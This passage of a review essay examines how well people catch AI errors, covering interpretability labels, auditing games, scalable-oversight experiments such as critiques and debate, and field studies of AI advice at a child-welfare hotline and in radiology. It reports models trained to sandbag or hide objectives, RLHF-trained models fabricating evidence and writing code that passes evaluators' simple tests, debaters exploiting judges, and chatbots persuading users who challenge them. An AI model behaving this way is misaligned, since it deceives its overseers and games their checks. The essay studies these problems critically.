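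### What a correct label leaves open

A label can predict perfectly when a feature is active and still name the wrong concept. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, point out that a feature can track a concept only because the concept tends to appear with whatever the feature actually responds to. A feature labelled "striped belly" might respond to the background that striped birds usually appear against. They tested this with pairs of artificial pictures that differ in one respect, such as whether a bird's belly is plain or striped. Autoencoders with more features tended to match human annotations better but respond less reliably to these controlled changes, so a good match alone can be misleading.

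The model may also represent a concept without using it. Researchers can check for this by artificially strengthening the concept and seeing whether the output changes as expected.

A model can also use a correctly labelled concept badly. One query to the medical retrieval system was about which laboratory tests newborns on oral retinoids need, and how often. The passage with the answer ranked 23rd, while a passage about acne patients that never mentioned children ranked fourth, helped by features labelled "laboratory", "retinoids" and "surveillance". The "infant health" feature favoured the right passage, but the others outweighed it.

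These labels appear accurate. An expert could predict when each feature would be active without knowing that the system would give too little weight to the patient's age. The 27 correct predictions therefore don't show that the experts could have predicted this or any other error.

The features did help to explain the error afterwards. The system ranks passages by comparing their features, so the features are part of its computation, unlike a rationale written after the answer. But the four features in the example account for only 35% of the right passage's match with the question and 53% of the wrong one's, so they leave out much of the reason for the ranking.

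### Learning from a chess program

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tested whether experts could learn concepts from inside a model. They used AlphaZero, which taught itself chess and plays better than any person. They searched its activations for patterns that accompanied plans lasting several moves, and kept the patterns that another AI could learn from examples and that contained information absent from human games.

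The researchers also tested whether AlphaZero used the concepts it represented. When they shifted its activations towards a known strategic theme, it solved more puzzles of that kind, which is evidence of use that a label can't provide.

Four leading grandmasters then tried puzzles based on the new concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried different puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

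| Grandmaster | Before | After | Puzzles in each set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 16 |

These percentages correspond to 13 right answers out of 52 before and 24 out of 52 after. All four grandmasters improved, but the study had no comparison group, and the second set may have been easier. The study also did not test whether the grandmasters would have learned as much from any other AlphaZero games. It is therefore moderate evidence that they learned something, and weaker evidence that looking inside the program was necessary.

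The grandmasters' comments show how their expertise helped them understand AlphaZero's moves. In one position, AlphaZero moved a bishop to provoke an opposing pawn into moving, and planned to retreat the bishop to the square where the grandmaster would have put it straight away. After seeing the analysis, the grandmaster called the move clever and explained how the pawn's new position would help White attack. A weaker player might have memorised the move without seeing why it worked.

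The experiment treated AlphaZero's choices as correct, so the grandmasters had no errors to catch. They sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move and then chose another, which counted as wrong. That willingness to reject the program's move could be useful if they were studying a program that made mistakes.

### Searching a model for hidden behaviour

In an auditing game, researchers train a model to have a secret objective or habit, and auditors who don't know what it is try to find it. This is closer to error detection than the chess study is, because the researchers know what the auditors should find. In a well-known game that Samuel Marks and colleagues ran in 2025, teams of people searched a language model for a hidden objective.

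Such games produce little data. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team examined ten models to find which were sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. Because only one team took part, the study couldn't estimate how often auditors would succeed. Several methods, including sparse autoencoders, looked promising only after the team knew which models were sandbagging. That is weak evidence that they would have worked beforehand, for much the same reason that concept tests are of little use to someone who doesn't already suspect a problem. The paper still concluded that people were better than automated auditors at detecting sandbagging.

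*AuditBench* (2026) replaced the human teams with AI agents, partly because expert auditors are scarce and can't repeat an audit once they know the answer. It includes 56 models that cover 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. The best tools overall relied only on questions to the model and analysis of its replies. Tools that inspected the model's internal computation helped in some cases, but their raw output was too long and noisy to use without several rounds of filtering. Agents sometimes failed to use relevant evidence that a tool had given them.

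AI agents may read such output differently from people, so this ranking of tools may not hold for human auditors. But it suggests that access to a model's internals isn't always more useful than careful questioning. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) adds that the hidden behaviours in all of these games come from narrow, artificial training, so it is unclear whether a tool that finds them would also find faults that arise naturally.

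### Which steps need which expertise

None of these experiments compared people with one kind of expertise to people with both, but the tasks give a fairly clear idea of what each step requires.

| Step | Expertise needed |
|---|---|
| Checking that a tool's output depends on what the model has learned | Method |
| Deleting a step or strengthening a feature to see whether the answer changes | Method |
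| Labelling a feature that responds to specialised texts or images | Subject |
| Deciding whether a cue is a legitimate reason for the answer | Subject |
| Thinking of a possible spurious cue and designing a test for it | Both |
| Judging whether the model combines its concepts correctly | Both |

Adebayo and colleagues mention a model for detecting hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner. An engineer could discover this by comparing the model's predictions for different scanners. But a clinician would be better able to explain why patients went to different scanners, and to judge whether the model would still work at a hospital that assigned them differently.

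The two kinds of expertise can come from different people. In the chess study, machine-learning researchers extracted the concepts and grandmasters interpreted the resulting plans. The same arrangement would suit the neonatal example. An engineer could measure how much each feature contributed to the ranking, and a paediatrician could decide how much the patient's age should count.

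## Experiments in which non-experts judge with help from AI

Engineers and doctors who can check a model together are scarce, but companies need many judgments to train their models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and developers adjust the first model so that its answers get higher predicted ratings. Because this rewards whatever the raters approve, errors they reliably notice become rarer. Training does nothing to remove errors they can't see, and may make them more common when the wrong answer looks better than the right one.

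Research on scalable oversight looks for ways to help people judge work they couldn't judge alone. Most of the proposed methods give people more text from AI models, but unlike an ordinary rationale, this text may argue against the answer.

### Sandwiching and the gap in expertise

Researchers can test help from AI with a design called sandwiching. It uses a task that experts can do and the participants can't, and a model whose ability lies between the two groups'. The participants supervise the model with the aid being tested, and the experts only score the result at the end. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia et al.) credits the idea to a 2021 proposal by Ajeya Cotra. If an aid brings non-experts close to the experts' level, it might also help experts supervise a model that is better than they are.

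In an early test, Samuel Bowman and colleagues (2022) had people answer questions with no help except a conversation with a model. These people answered more questions correctly than either unaided people or the model alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data in *Confirmation bias* and found that on factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. They suggest that many participants answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. That strategy lets a person and a model together outperform either one alone without anyone catching a flaw in the model's reasoning, and it stops working once the model knows everything the person knows. The lower accuracy in longer conversations doesn't prove that participants did this, since people may also have talked longer about harder questions.

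The gap between experts and skilled non-experts can be very large. GPQA (2023) contains 448 multiple-choice questions that specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote to be hard to look up. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), people who had or were pursuing a PhD in the relevant field got 65% right, or 74% after discounting questions they later identified as flawed. Skilled people from outside the field got 34%, compared with 25% expected from guessing, despite having full web access and spending more than 30 minutes per question on average.

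Models have since passed both groups. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026) lists three models that answer about 95% of a hard subset correctly, and Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models. The subset includes only questions that both of the experts who checked them got right, so the 95% isn't directly comparable with the 65%. Still, current models no longer score between the two groups on these questions, so a sandwiching experiment now needs harder questions, older models, or an answer key that experts have already agreed on.

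### Training a model to win approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training models to win people's approval makes their errors harder to catch. They trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write computer programs. For the stories, one version of the reward came from a model that imitated people's ratings of similar answers, and another came from a model of people's general preferences among chatbot responses. For the programs, the reward depended on passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had found that people mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

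People then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which was which. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes for each story question, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes for each program. The table covers only problems the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
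|---|---|---|
| Stories, ratings of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' accuracy hardly improved. After training, they supported wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence and contradicted themselves less often. Their programs became harder to read, and wrong ones could pass all of an evaluator's tests. One such program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's full test set, compared with 58.3% for the program from before training. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the model misled people far less often.

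Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute this evidence in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, written for the machine-learning conference ICLR. They found that the training code had cut the stories so short that at least 86% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. The models that supplied the rewards never saw the stories. When they fixed both problems and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories short again, the newer model barely improved, but it didn't show the original pattern of reward rising while accuracy fell. They re-ran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study.

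Evaluators did accept more of the trained models' errors, and the criticism doesn't change that. But it undermines the claim that ordinary training produces such models. If a model lacks the information to answer correctly and its reward can't depend on the correct answer, it can only learn to be persuasive. If raters don't understand the subject, the reward also can't depend on whether an answer is correct, and developers can't avoid that problem as easily as they can avoid cutting off a story.

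### Model-written critiques

One proposed remedy is to give the rater a list of possible flaws. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to criticise short summaries of a text. One summary said a story was set in a medieval kingdom, and the useful criticism was that it was set in the video game Minecraft. Anyone can confirm this by checking the story, because it names the game.

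People who saw the model's critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who worked alone, and about 50% more of the flaws that other people had deliberately hidden in misleading summaries. The hidden flaws are better evidence because the researchers knew in advance what a reviewer should find. But most of the extra flaws came directly from the model's critiques, so the experiment is stronger evidence that people could use good criticism than that they became better critics. The number of flaws found also doesn't measure whether people correctly accepted sound summaries, and the model had to produce a criticism even when the summary was perfect.

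In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained an AI critic called CriticGPT to review code written by ChatGPT. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into the code and recorded them. Other contractors, with a median of five years' experience in the programming language, then reviewed the code, typically taking about 50 minutes per example. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than these reviewers did, even though the people inserting them had tried to choose bugs that a critic would sometimes miss.

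The reviewers were programmers, but they often didn't know the particular code library. In one example, ChatGPT had to write a program that restricted access to files in a folder called "/safedir", and the program checked only whether a file's address started with the name of that folder. The critic pointed out that somebody could get around this by giving another folder a similar name. A programmer who hadn't thought of this could still see at once that the critic was right.

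CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist and flagged trivial problems. Longer critiques caught more real problems but contained more false alarms. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's comments caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones. They often deleted comments but less often added any, so they contributed mainly by filtering. Filtering requires enough knowledge to recognise a false alarm, and a rater without it may penalise a correct answer.

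It is less clear how much people preferred the critiques, because two sources give the same figure for different comparisons. McAleese and colleagues report that contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases with naturally occurring errors. OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4* gives 63% for a preference over ChatGPT's critiques. The number of bugs caught is a better measure of error detection than preference. CriticGPT also found hundreds of errors in training data that human raters had marked as flawless, and RLHF might reward such errors.

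### Questions to look up

Another idea is decomposition, which breaks a hard question into parts that a non-expert can check. The second experiment by Recchia and colleagues tested something similar. They paid 106 freelancers to judge GPT-4's answers to 48 questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language. Participants knew that the AI was usually right, and had about 20 minutes to research each question online. Half also received a list, written by GPT-4, of things to look up.

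For example, one question asked for the Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The two options differed in a single word, *klaku* or *krixa*, and the first two items on GPT-4's list were to look up what each word meant, which anyone with a dictionary could do. But specialists judged that only about 40% of the items on all the lists were likely to help a non-expert.

Participants with the lists got 73% of the questions right, and those without them got 74%. Accepting every answer would have scored 75%. Participants' research made them more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong, perhaps because they found support for some of its individual claims and took this as evidence for the conclusion. This resembles the earlier problem with true observations about a mole.

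Ten more people researched the questions without seeing any AI answer, and they also got 73% right. Two of them scored higher than all 106 people who had AI help. Ten people are too few to show that working alone is better, but the result suggests that some people can do the research well. The experiment is a limited test of decomposition, since better questions might have helped and nobody checked the parts separately before combining them.

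### Debate between two AI advisers

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge decides which is right. They hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than to refute. Experiments often compare debate with consultancy, in which researchers assign a single adviser an answer to argue for, and that answer is wrong half the time.

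Julian Michael and colleagues (2023) and Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) found that judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy. The questions were mostly about stories that the debaters could read but the judges could not. In the 2024 study, making debaters more persuasive helped judges find the right answer, but more capable single advisers made judges less accurate because judges agreed with them more often. The presence of an opponent seems to explain the difference.

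Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, found a similar advantage on claims about COVID-19. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views on the disease and 34 sceptics. GPT-4o played every adviser and could cite reference sources, and participants could question it. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate, but went from 61.4% to 60.0% with one adviser. The difference between debate and one adviser was clear among people with mainstream views, but not statistically significant among sceptics.

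In the paper's detailed results, people chose the right answer about 84% of the time when a single adviser argued for it, but rejected the wrong answer only about 37% of the time when the adviser argued for that one. In a debate, where someone always argues for the wrong answer, people rejected it 70% of the time. Adding an opponent therefore improved accuracy greatly when the single adviser would have been wrong, and reduced it somewhat when the adviser would have been right.

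A real assistant isn't wrong half the time. If it is right with probability p and people respond as they did here, their average accuracy with one adviser is

0.84p + 0.37(1 − p).

This equals debate's 70% when p is about 0.70. With a more accurate adviser, people would do better on average without the debate than with it, though they would still catch far fewer errors. The calculation is rough because people would probably defer more to an adviser they knew was usually right.

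The first experiment by Recchia and colleagues used a more realistic adviser, whose initial answers were right 75% of the time. The 192 participants each discussed four questions with a chatbot, and half first read an argument for each answer, which amounts to a one-round debate. Those who read both arguments were right 73% of the time and the others 69%, which isn't a significant difference. Someone who accepted every initial answer would have scored 75%. In an exploratory analysis, people who had read both arguments did better than the others when the initial answer was wrong, as people did with two-sided rationales in the exam experiment.

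Participants in the two groups reached the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the initial answer was wrong. In 20 of these, the chatbot had switched to arguing for the right answer. In 40, people had drawn out contradictions or pieced together useful information, which took some skill but wouldn't help against a model that is wrong but consistent. As of 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which people judging a modern frontier model did better with any such aid than with an adviser that simply argued for the answer it believed.

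In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate without giving the debaters a hidden text. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about obscure scientific and technological developments, such as whether US policy in the 1970s had restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft. Judges' accuracy rose significantly with debate, from 41.3% to 57.6%, but fell slightly with a single adviser, from 51.3% to 48.8%.

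The size of this gain is uncertain. The percentages correspond to 38 and then 53 right answers from 92 people, and guessing would have produced about 46. The debate group may therefore have started low partly by chance, and if so, some improvement was likely anyway. In two other groups that read debates, accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% and from 50.5% to 54.3%, but neither gain was significant after correction for multiple tests. Together, the three groups suggest that debate helps but still leaves judges wrong about 40% of the time.

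Judges' confidence after a debate was a useful sign of whether they were right. In a pooled analysis, people who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74% of the time. Discussing the debate with other people didn't improve accuracy, but combining independent votes may have.

### Persuading or informing the judge

The main objection to debate is that the better speaker may win even when wrong. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. The researchers rewrote one side's speeches to be longer, use more jargon, contain logical fallacies or exploit people's tendency to stick with what they hear first. Each of 369 people judged one debate. The rewriting shifted verdicts towards the side that used it by 8.6 points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to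 14.2). The researchers kept only rewritten debates that changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric may have less effect.

Defenders of debate can reply that an opponent can point to a flaw that the judge can check, such as a misquoted sentence or a wrong sum. This is the verifiability argument, with a second model looking for the flaw. The detective experiment didn't really test this reply. Liu and colleagues added fallacies or jargon to one side's speeches but left the other side's unchanged, so the opponent never responded to the additions. People who correctly identified which side had used such tactics were less likely to believe that side (48%, against 63% of the others). An opponent who exposed the tactics might therefore help, although people may also have called a side biased because they already disbelieved it.

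Judges who explained their verdict by physical evidence were right much more often than those who relied on motive or opportunity. That result fits the reply too, but there were only four stories, and some may have had better physical evidence. Judges were also right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, but the speaking order never changed within a story, so the two stories in which the true side spoke first may just have been easier.

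The experiments differ in what the debaters had to point to:

| Experiment | What the debaters had | Judges' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues; Khan and colleagues | A hidden story, which they could quote | Higher than with one adviser |
| Rahman and colleagues | Reference sources, which they could cite | 70.1%, against 60.0% with one adviser |
| Liu and colleagues | A hidden story, whose facts they retold | About half right |
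| Recchia and colleagues, first experiment | The model's own knowledge | 73%, against 69% with one adviser |
| Carro and colleagues | The model's own knowledge | 57.6%, against 48.8% with one adviser |

The evidence for debate's advantage is strongest where debaters could quote or cite a text. This comparison across experiments is loose because the questions, models and participants all differed. In the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues, the people who read both arguments also talked to the chatbot.

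Hiding a story from the judge also makes the task easier in one respect, because the judge could understand the missing text and a well-chosen quotation can supply what they need. The non-experts who took GPQA could read anything on the web and still got only 34%. A debater could show them the decisive equation, but they would also have to understand why it was decisive.

Training may make this problem worse. Recchia and colleagues point out in the *FindTheFlaws* paper that a model may be right because it recognises a complex pattern it can't put into words. If developers reward the model for winning debates, it may learn to choose the answer that's easier to defend.

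Researchers have begun to train models through debate, mostly with AI judges. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studies debate mainly as a source of training rewards rather than as help for people. Carro and colleagues describe one experiment in which debate training improved mathematical reasoning but also taught debaters to exploit the judge. In another, it reduced the exploitation of flawed rewards compared with ordinary training on AI feedback. AI judges may not respond to debates as people do. In Carro and colleagues' own tests without induced beliefs, reading a debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%.

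## Observations of professionals using AI at work

The judges in most of those experiments knew little beyond what the researchers and the AI told them. People who use AI in their jobs can often consult other sources, such as a case file, an earlier scan or the person on the phone. Their decisions affect real families and patients, and they are usually short of time. But researchers who study them can't choose when the AI will be wrong and often never learn the right answer, so few of these studies can estimate how often people catch the AI's errors.

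### Wrong risk scores at a child-welfare hotline

Call workers at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016, the county gave them a program that scores each case from 1 to 20, based on how likely the children are to end up in care or be the subject of another call. If the score for ending up in care is 18 or more, the program labels the case a mandatory investigation, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to close it. For a time, a software fault made the program read some families' records as zeros and show the wrong score. Most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones, but some were more than 12 points too low.

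De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores the workers had seen and the decisions they had made. Workers investigated 66% of all cases labelled mandatory and 57% of those labelled mandatory by mistake, so they overrode 43% of the mistaken labels and less than 34% of the correct ones.

Overreliance explains at most part of the remaining 57%. A label was mistaken if the model would not have produced it from the right data, but a family with a mistaken label may still have needed a visit, and workers investigated about 45% of all cases. The researchers also couldn't reproduce the fault on older calls, so they couldn't tell how workers would have treated the same families without the program.

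The results for scores that were too low are more impressive. These are the cases where workers saw a score between 11 and 15:

| Score on the screen | Cases investigated | Investigated families who then received services |
|---|---|---|
| Too low | almost 60% | more than half |
| Correct or too high | about 30% | 15% |

The last column matters because it doesn't depend on the model. A social worker visited each of these families and decided whether to open a case, and the families whose scores were too low needed help much more often. Nobody visited the families the hotline workers screened out, so the study doesn't show how many children those workers missed.

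Workers were worse at noticing scores that were too high than scores that were too low. Outside the highest range, they investigated cases with inflated scores about as often as cases with correct ones, possibly because the fault mostly replaced real entries with zeros. A worker who opened the file could see history missing from the score, and noticing this is probably easier than judging that a high score overstates the danger.

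The program didn't explain its scores, but the workers had information from the call, which the model didn't use, and the county's records, which still contained the correct data. They apparently didn't know about the fault, but they could doubt a wrong score without knowing its cause. Someone who has heard the caller and read the file can judge the risk herself, and her judgment will often differ from the score when the score is wrong. Radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment seem to have resisted wrong advice in the same way.

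The workers did use the score, which matters because a worker who ignored it completely would also appear to correct its mistakes. After the program arrived, they investigated 71% of the cases that deserved the mandatory label, up from 58% before, with a sharp jump in the first month. Yet once the program was in use, they investigated such cases about equally often whether the score on the screen was high or far too low. It is unclear why the program's arrival made a difference if the number on the screen did not. The program may have prompted workers to read the records more carefully, or the families affected by the fault may have differed from the others in ways that made the danger more obvious.

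De-Arteaga and colleagues can only guess how an explanation would have affected the workers. If the screen had listed the data behind each score, a worker might have noticed that it showed zero earlier reports when the file showed several, much as participants in the meal experiment could spot a missing ingredient. But workers might also have trusted the list and stopped opening the file. That risk is worth taking seriously because, in the hiring experiment, people who saw the AI's reasoning made slightly less use of a score that only they had.

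All of these workers had learned to screen calls before the program existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people who start the job with a score already on the screen will learn to read the records as well. The World Economic Forum's opinion piece *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues that people keep the skill needed to oversee an AI only by practising the work the AI now does. The hotline data can't show whether this is true, but if it is, an office could gradually lose its ability to catch errors as experienced staff leave.

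### Radiologists with unexplained results

The hotline study shows what workers decided but not how they reached their decisions. For *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) observed radiologists in three departments of a major American hospital. One department used an AI tool to diagnose breast cancer, another to diagnose lung cancer, and the third to estimate bone age, a measure of a child's physical development. The tools gave results without explaining them. In all three departments, the results often differed from the radiologist's first judgment and left her less certain.

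Only the radiologists diagnosing lung cancer regularly combined the tool's results with their own judgment. They used what Lebovitz and colleagues call "AI interrogation practices", working out how the tool's result related to their own view and reconciling the two when they differed. For example, if a tool marked a spot on a lung scan that a radiologist had passed over, she could go back to the scan instead of just accepting or dismissing the mark, and consider what might have made the tool respond there and whether that would change her diagnosis.

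In the other two departments, radiologists either regularly ignored the tool or accepted its results without much thought. Neither habit helps them tell right results from wrong ones. "We're stuck between distrust and dependence," Pranav Rajpurkar says in RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025), and that fairly describes both departments. In a 2025 editorial about radiology, he and Eric Topol argue that doctors and AI should have clearly separate roles.

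The lung radiologists had no better explanations than their colleagues, so a professional can engage seriously with an AI's result without an explanation. They did so by spending time on the results, although they were already overworked. Lebovitz and colleagues also point out that someone with so little time might not understand a tool even with full access to its data and logic.

We can't safely conclude from this kind of study that questioning the tool made diagnoses more accurate, because it describes how people work and doesn't count how many of the tool's errors they catch. The departments also used different tools to diagnose different diseases. The lung radiologists may have questioned their tool because its results were more often worth the effort.

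### Written rationales under a time limit

A field experiment at MIT Solve, an organisation that funds projects with a social purpose, comes closer to isolating the effect of explanations. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *The Narrative AI Advantage*, randomly chose 48 of the 531 applications to a competition on health equity. They had 228 people make a total of 3,002 decisions about which applications should go on to outside judges. Each person worked under two of three conditions: without AI, with GPT-4's recommendation to pass or reject, or with the recommendation and a written rationale.

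Of the 228 screeners, 20 were MIT Solve staff, who normally do this work, and 52 were reviewers and others connected with the organisation. The remaining 156 were mostly students, including 113 business undergraduates who took part for course credit. Some accounts of the study wrongly describe all 228 as experienced evaluators.

An application could fail for a factual reason, such as not having a prototype, or on a matter of opinion, such as not being good enough to deserve a judge's time. The table shows the share of decisions that matched GPT-4's recommendation. People in the first column had not seen the recommendation, so any matches there were decisions they reached independently.

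| GPT-4's recommendation | No AI | Recommendation only | With rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Reject on a matter of fact | 59% | 82% | 79% |
| Reject on a matter of opinion | 24% | 44% | 56% |
| All applications | 54% | 73% | 75% |

Rationales raised overall agreement with GPT-4 by only two points, but they raised it by 12 points when GPT-4 rejected an application on a matter of opinion. People would have disagreed with GPT-4 most often in these cases. They also had the least to check a rationale against, because a screener can look for a prototype in an application but can't find anything there that settles whether the idea is good enough.

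Agreeing with a rejection isn't necessarily a mistake. The researchers had set GPT-4's threshold to reject more than half of the applications, as the organisers wanted, while people without AI passed 68%. Outside judges later rated all 48 applications, and people were better at picking the ones the judges liked when they had AI recommendations, with or without rationales. For innovativeness, the gap between the average ratings of passed and rejected applications was 0.15 points without AI, 0.37 with recommendations alone and 0.31 with rationales. For feasibility, the gap was slightly larger with rationales than with recommendations alone. Lane and colleagues conclude that recommendations alone led to better choices than rationales did, but these differences are small compared with their margins of error. The conference version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating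 Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), makes the safer claim that rationales increased compliance without improving quality.

Wright's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (2026) reports that, in a 2026 version of the study, rationales suppressed "productive overrides", where a person correctly rejects a flawed recommendation, and substantially increased the number of good applications that people rejected. A panel of four experts supplied the right answers. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a consultancy's summary, adds that rationales also reduced the number of weak applications that people passed. So rationales seem to have reduced one kind of error but increased another. Neither account gives the rates, but the overall effect looks bad at this stage, because a weak application that passes only takes up some of a judge's time, while a good one that fails is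 out of the competition.

Time pressure probably contributed. Screeners had two and a half minutes per application, and they took about as long with rationales as without them. GPT-4 wrote around 200 words, apparently for each of the five criteria. Reading 1,000 words takes about four minutes at an ordinary speed, so screeners couldn't have read all of the rationales carefully as well as the application. Reading GPT-4's case for rejection also left them less time to look for reasons to disagree. The result might have been different with ten minutes per application.

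Experts and non-experts responded similarly to GPT-4's rejections. The "experts" were people connected with MIT Solve, including its financial sponsors, and didn't necessarily know about health care. When GPT-4 rejected an application on a matter of opinion, adding a rationale to the recommendation raised agreement by about 14 points among experts and 11 among non-experts, a difference well within the margin of error. When GPT-4 recommended passing an application, its recommendation with a rationale raised the pass rate by 16 points among non-experts and only 3 among experts, compared with no AI. The recommendation alone raised it by about 14 points among non-experts and 7 among experts. This is some evidence that experts were less easily swayed by favourable advice with a rationale, but it doesn't establish that the rationale was the reason.

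The researchers also recorded mouse clicks. When GPT-4 gave a rationale for rejecting an application on factual grounds, people who clicked more were more likely to overrule it. Lane and colleagues see this as an early sign of a separate skill in working with AI. It could just as easily mean that people who already disagreed clicked more because they were looking for support.

Elsewhere, people have overruled an algorithm too often because they could see how it works. In a 2022 working paper on staff at a fashion company, DeStefano and colleagues describe "overconfident troubleshooting", in which people reject an interpretable algorithm's advice because they think they understand a complex process better than they do. Staff were more willing to accept an algorithm they couldn't interpret if respected colleagues had helped develop and test it. This can be sensible, because a colleague who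 has tested the algorithm may know its track record.

### Questioning a chatbot

Unlike the radiologists, people who use chatbots at work can ask their tools for reasons, but the replies may make errors harder to catch. MIT Sloan describes a study, *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, in which GPT-4 responded to challenges with more persuasion. Harvard's D^3 Institute reports the same pattern, which it calls "persuasion bombing", among professionals who tried to validate a model's output. Hila Lifshitz, who also worked on the radiology study, concludes that "the entire human-in-the-loop architecture is compromised."

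The finding is a good reason to check a chatbot's answer against an independent source, but it is weak grounds for giving up on human oversight. GPT-4 is an old model, and the answer a model defends is sometimes correct. The hotline workers also show that a person can oversee an AI without discussing anything with it. They checked its scores against a call and a set of records that the program could not change.

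Researchers at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University surveyed 319 people who use generative AI in their jobs, from social workers to programmers, and collected more than 900 examples of how they had used it. *Study Finds That People Who Entrust Tasks to AI Are Losing Critical Thinking Skills* (Al-Sibai, 2025) reports that people who trusted the AI more said they had thought less critically about its output. The article's title is misleading, because a one-time survey can't show that anyone is losing a skill. People may also have been right to spend less effort on tasks that the AI does well. A more worrying finding is that people who suspect an error don't always have the expertise to correct it, according to one of the researchers in Fast Company Middle East's account of the study.

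Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that motivating people to oversee an AI becomes harder and more expensive as the AI becomes more reliable. Under the earlier rule for when to check an answer, if errors become a tenth as common and checking takes the same effort, the reward for catching one has to be ten times as large to make the check worthwhile.

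Okoone suggests that employers test whether their staff catch deliberately planted errors. This would show employers what share of errors their own staff detect. It would also make errors more common, which would give staff more reason to look for them.

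## Meta-analyses of explanation experiments

Observers in workplaces can rarely count an AI's errors, and experiments that do count them have produced conflicting results on whether explanations help. A meta-analysis combines many experiments to estimate an average effect more precisely than one experiment can. The main meta-analyses all found that explanations add little to people's average accuracy, but none of them combined results on how often people catch the AI's errors.

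### Pooling and heterogeneity

A five-point gain may be large on one task and trivial on another. To compare results across tasks, researchers divide the difference between two groups' average scores by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores vary. In an early experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, people judged whether meals exceeded a certain fat content. Average scores were 74% with explanations and 68% with the AI's answers alone, according to *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022). The standard deviation was about 12 points, so the standardised difference is (74 − 68) ÷ 12, or about 0.5.

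A meta-analysis averages these differences and gives more weight to the more precise experiments. In the usual model, the weight of experiment i is

wᵢ = 1 ÷ (vᵢ + τ²),

where vᵢ is the uncertainty due to the experiment's limited sample and τ² is the variance of the true effect from one experiment to another. Statisticians call this second kind of variation heterogeneity. They often report it as I², the percentage of the variation in results that chance sampling can't account for. When I² is high, the average may describe no particular experiment well. An average near zero could mean that explanations never matter, or that they help in half of the experiments and do harm in the other half.

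### Explained and unexplained AI

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 27 articles on explainable AI (XAI) from 2020 to 2024. Participants made choices such as whether a mushroom was edible or whether a borrower would repay a loan, and performance was the share of choices they got right.

People who had an AI with explanations did better than people who had no help, by 0.52 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.76), but the AI's answers alone could have produced this gain. The comparison with people who saw the same kind of answers without explanations is more relevant, and there the difference was only 0.09 standard deviations (0.01 to 0.16), with 7,706 participants.

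In the experiments Schemmer and colleagues list for this comparison, the standard deviations run from about 5 to 12 points. An effect of 0.09 would therefore be about half a point to one point of accuracy, or at most about one more right answer in 100 decisions. If we randomly picked one person with explanations and one without, the person with explanations would have the higher score about 52.5% of the time.

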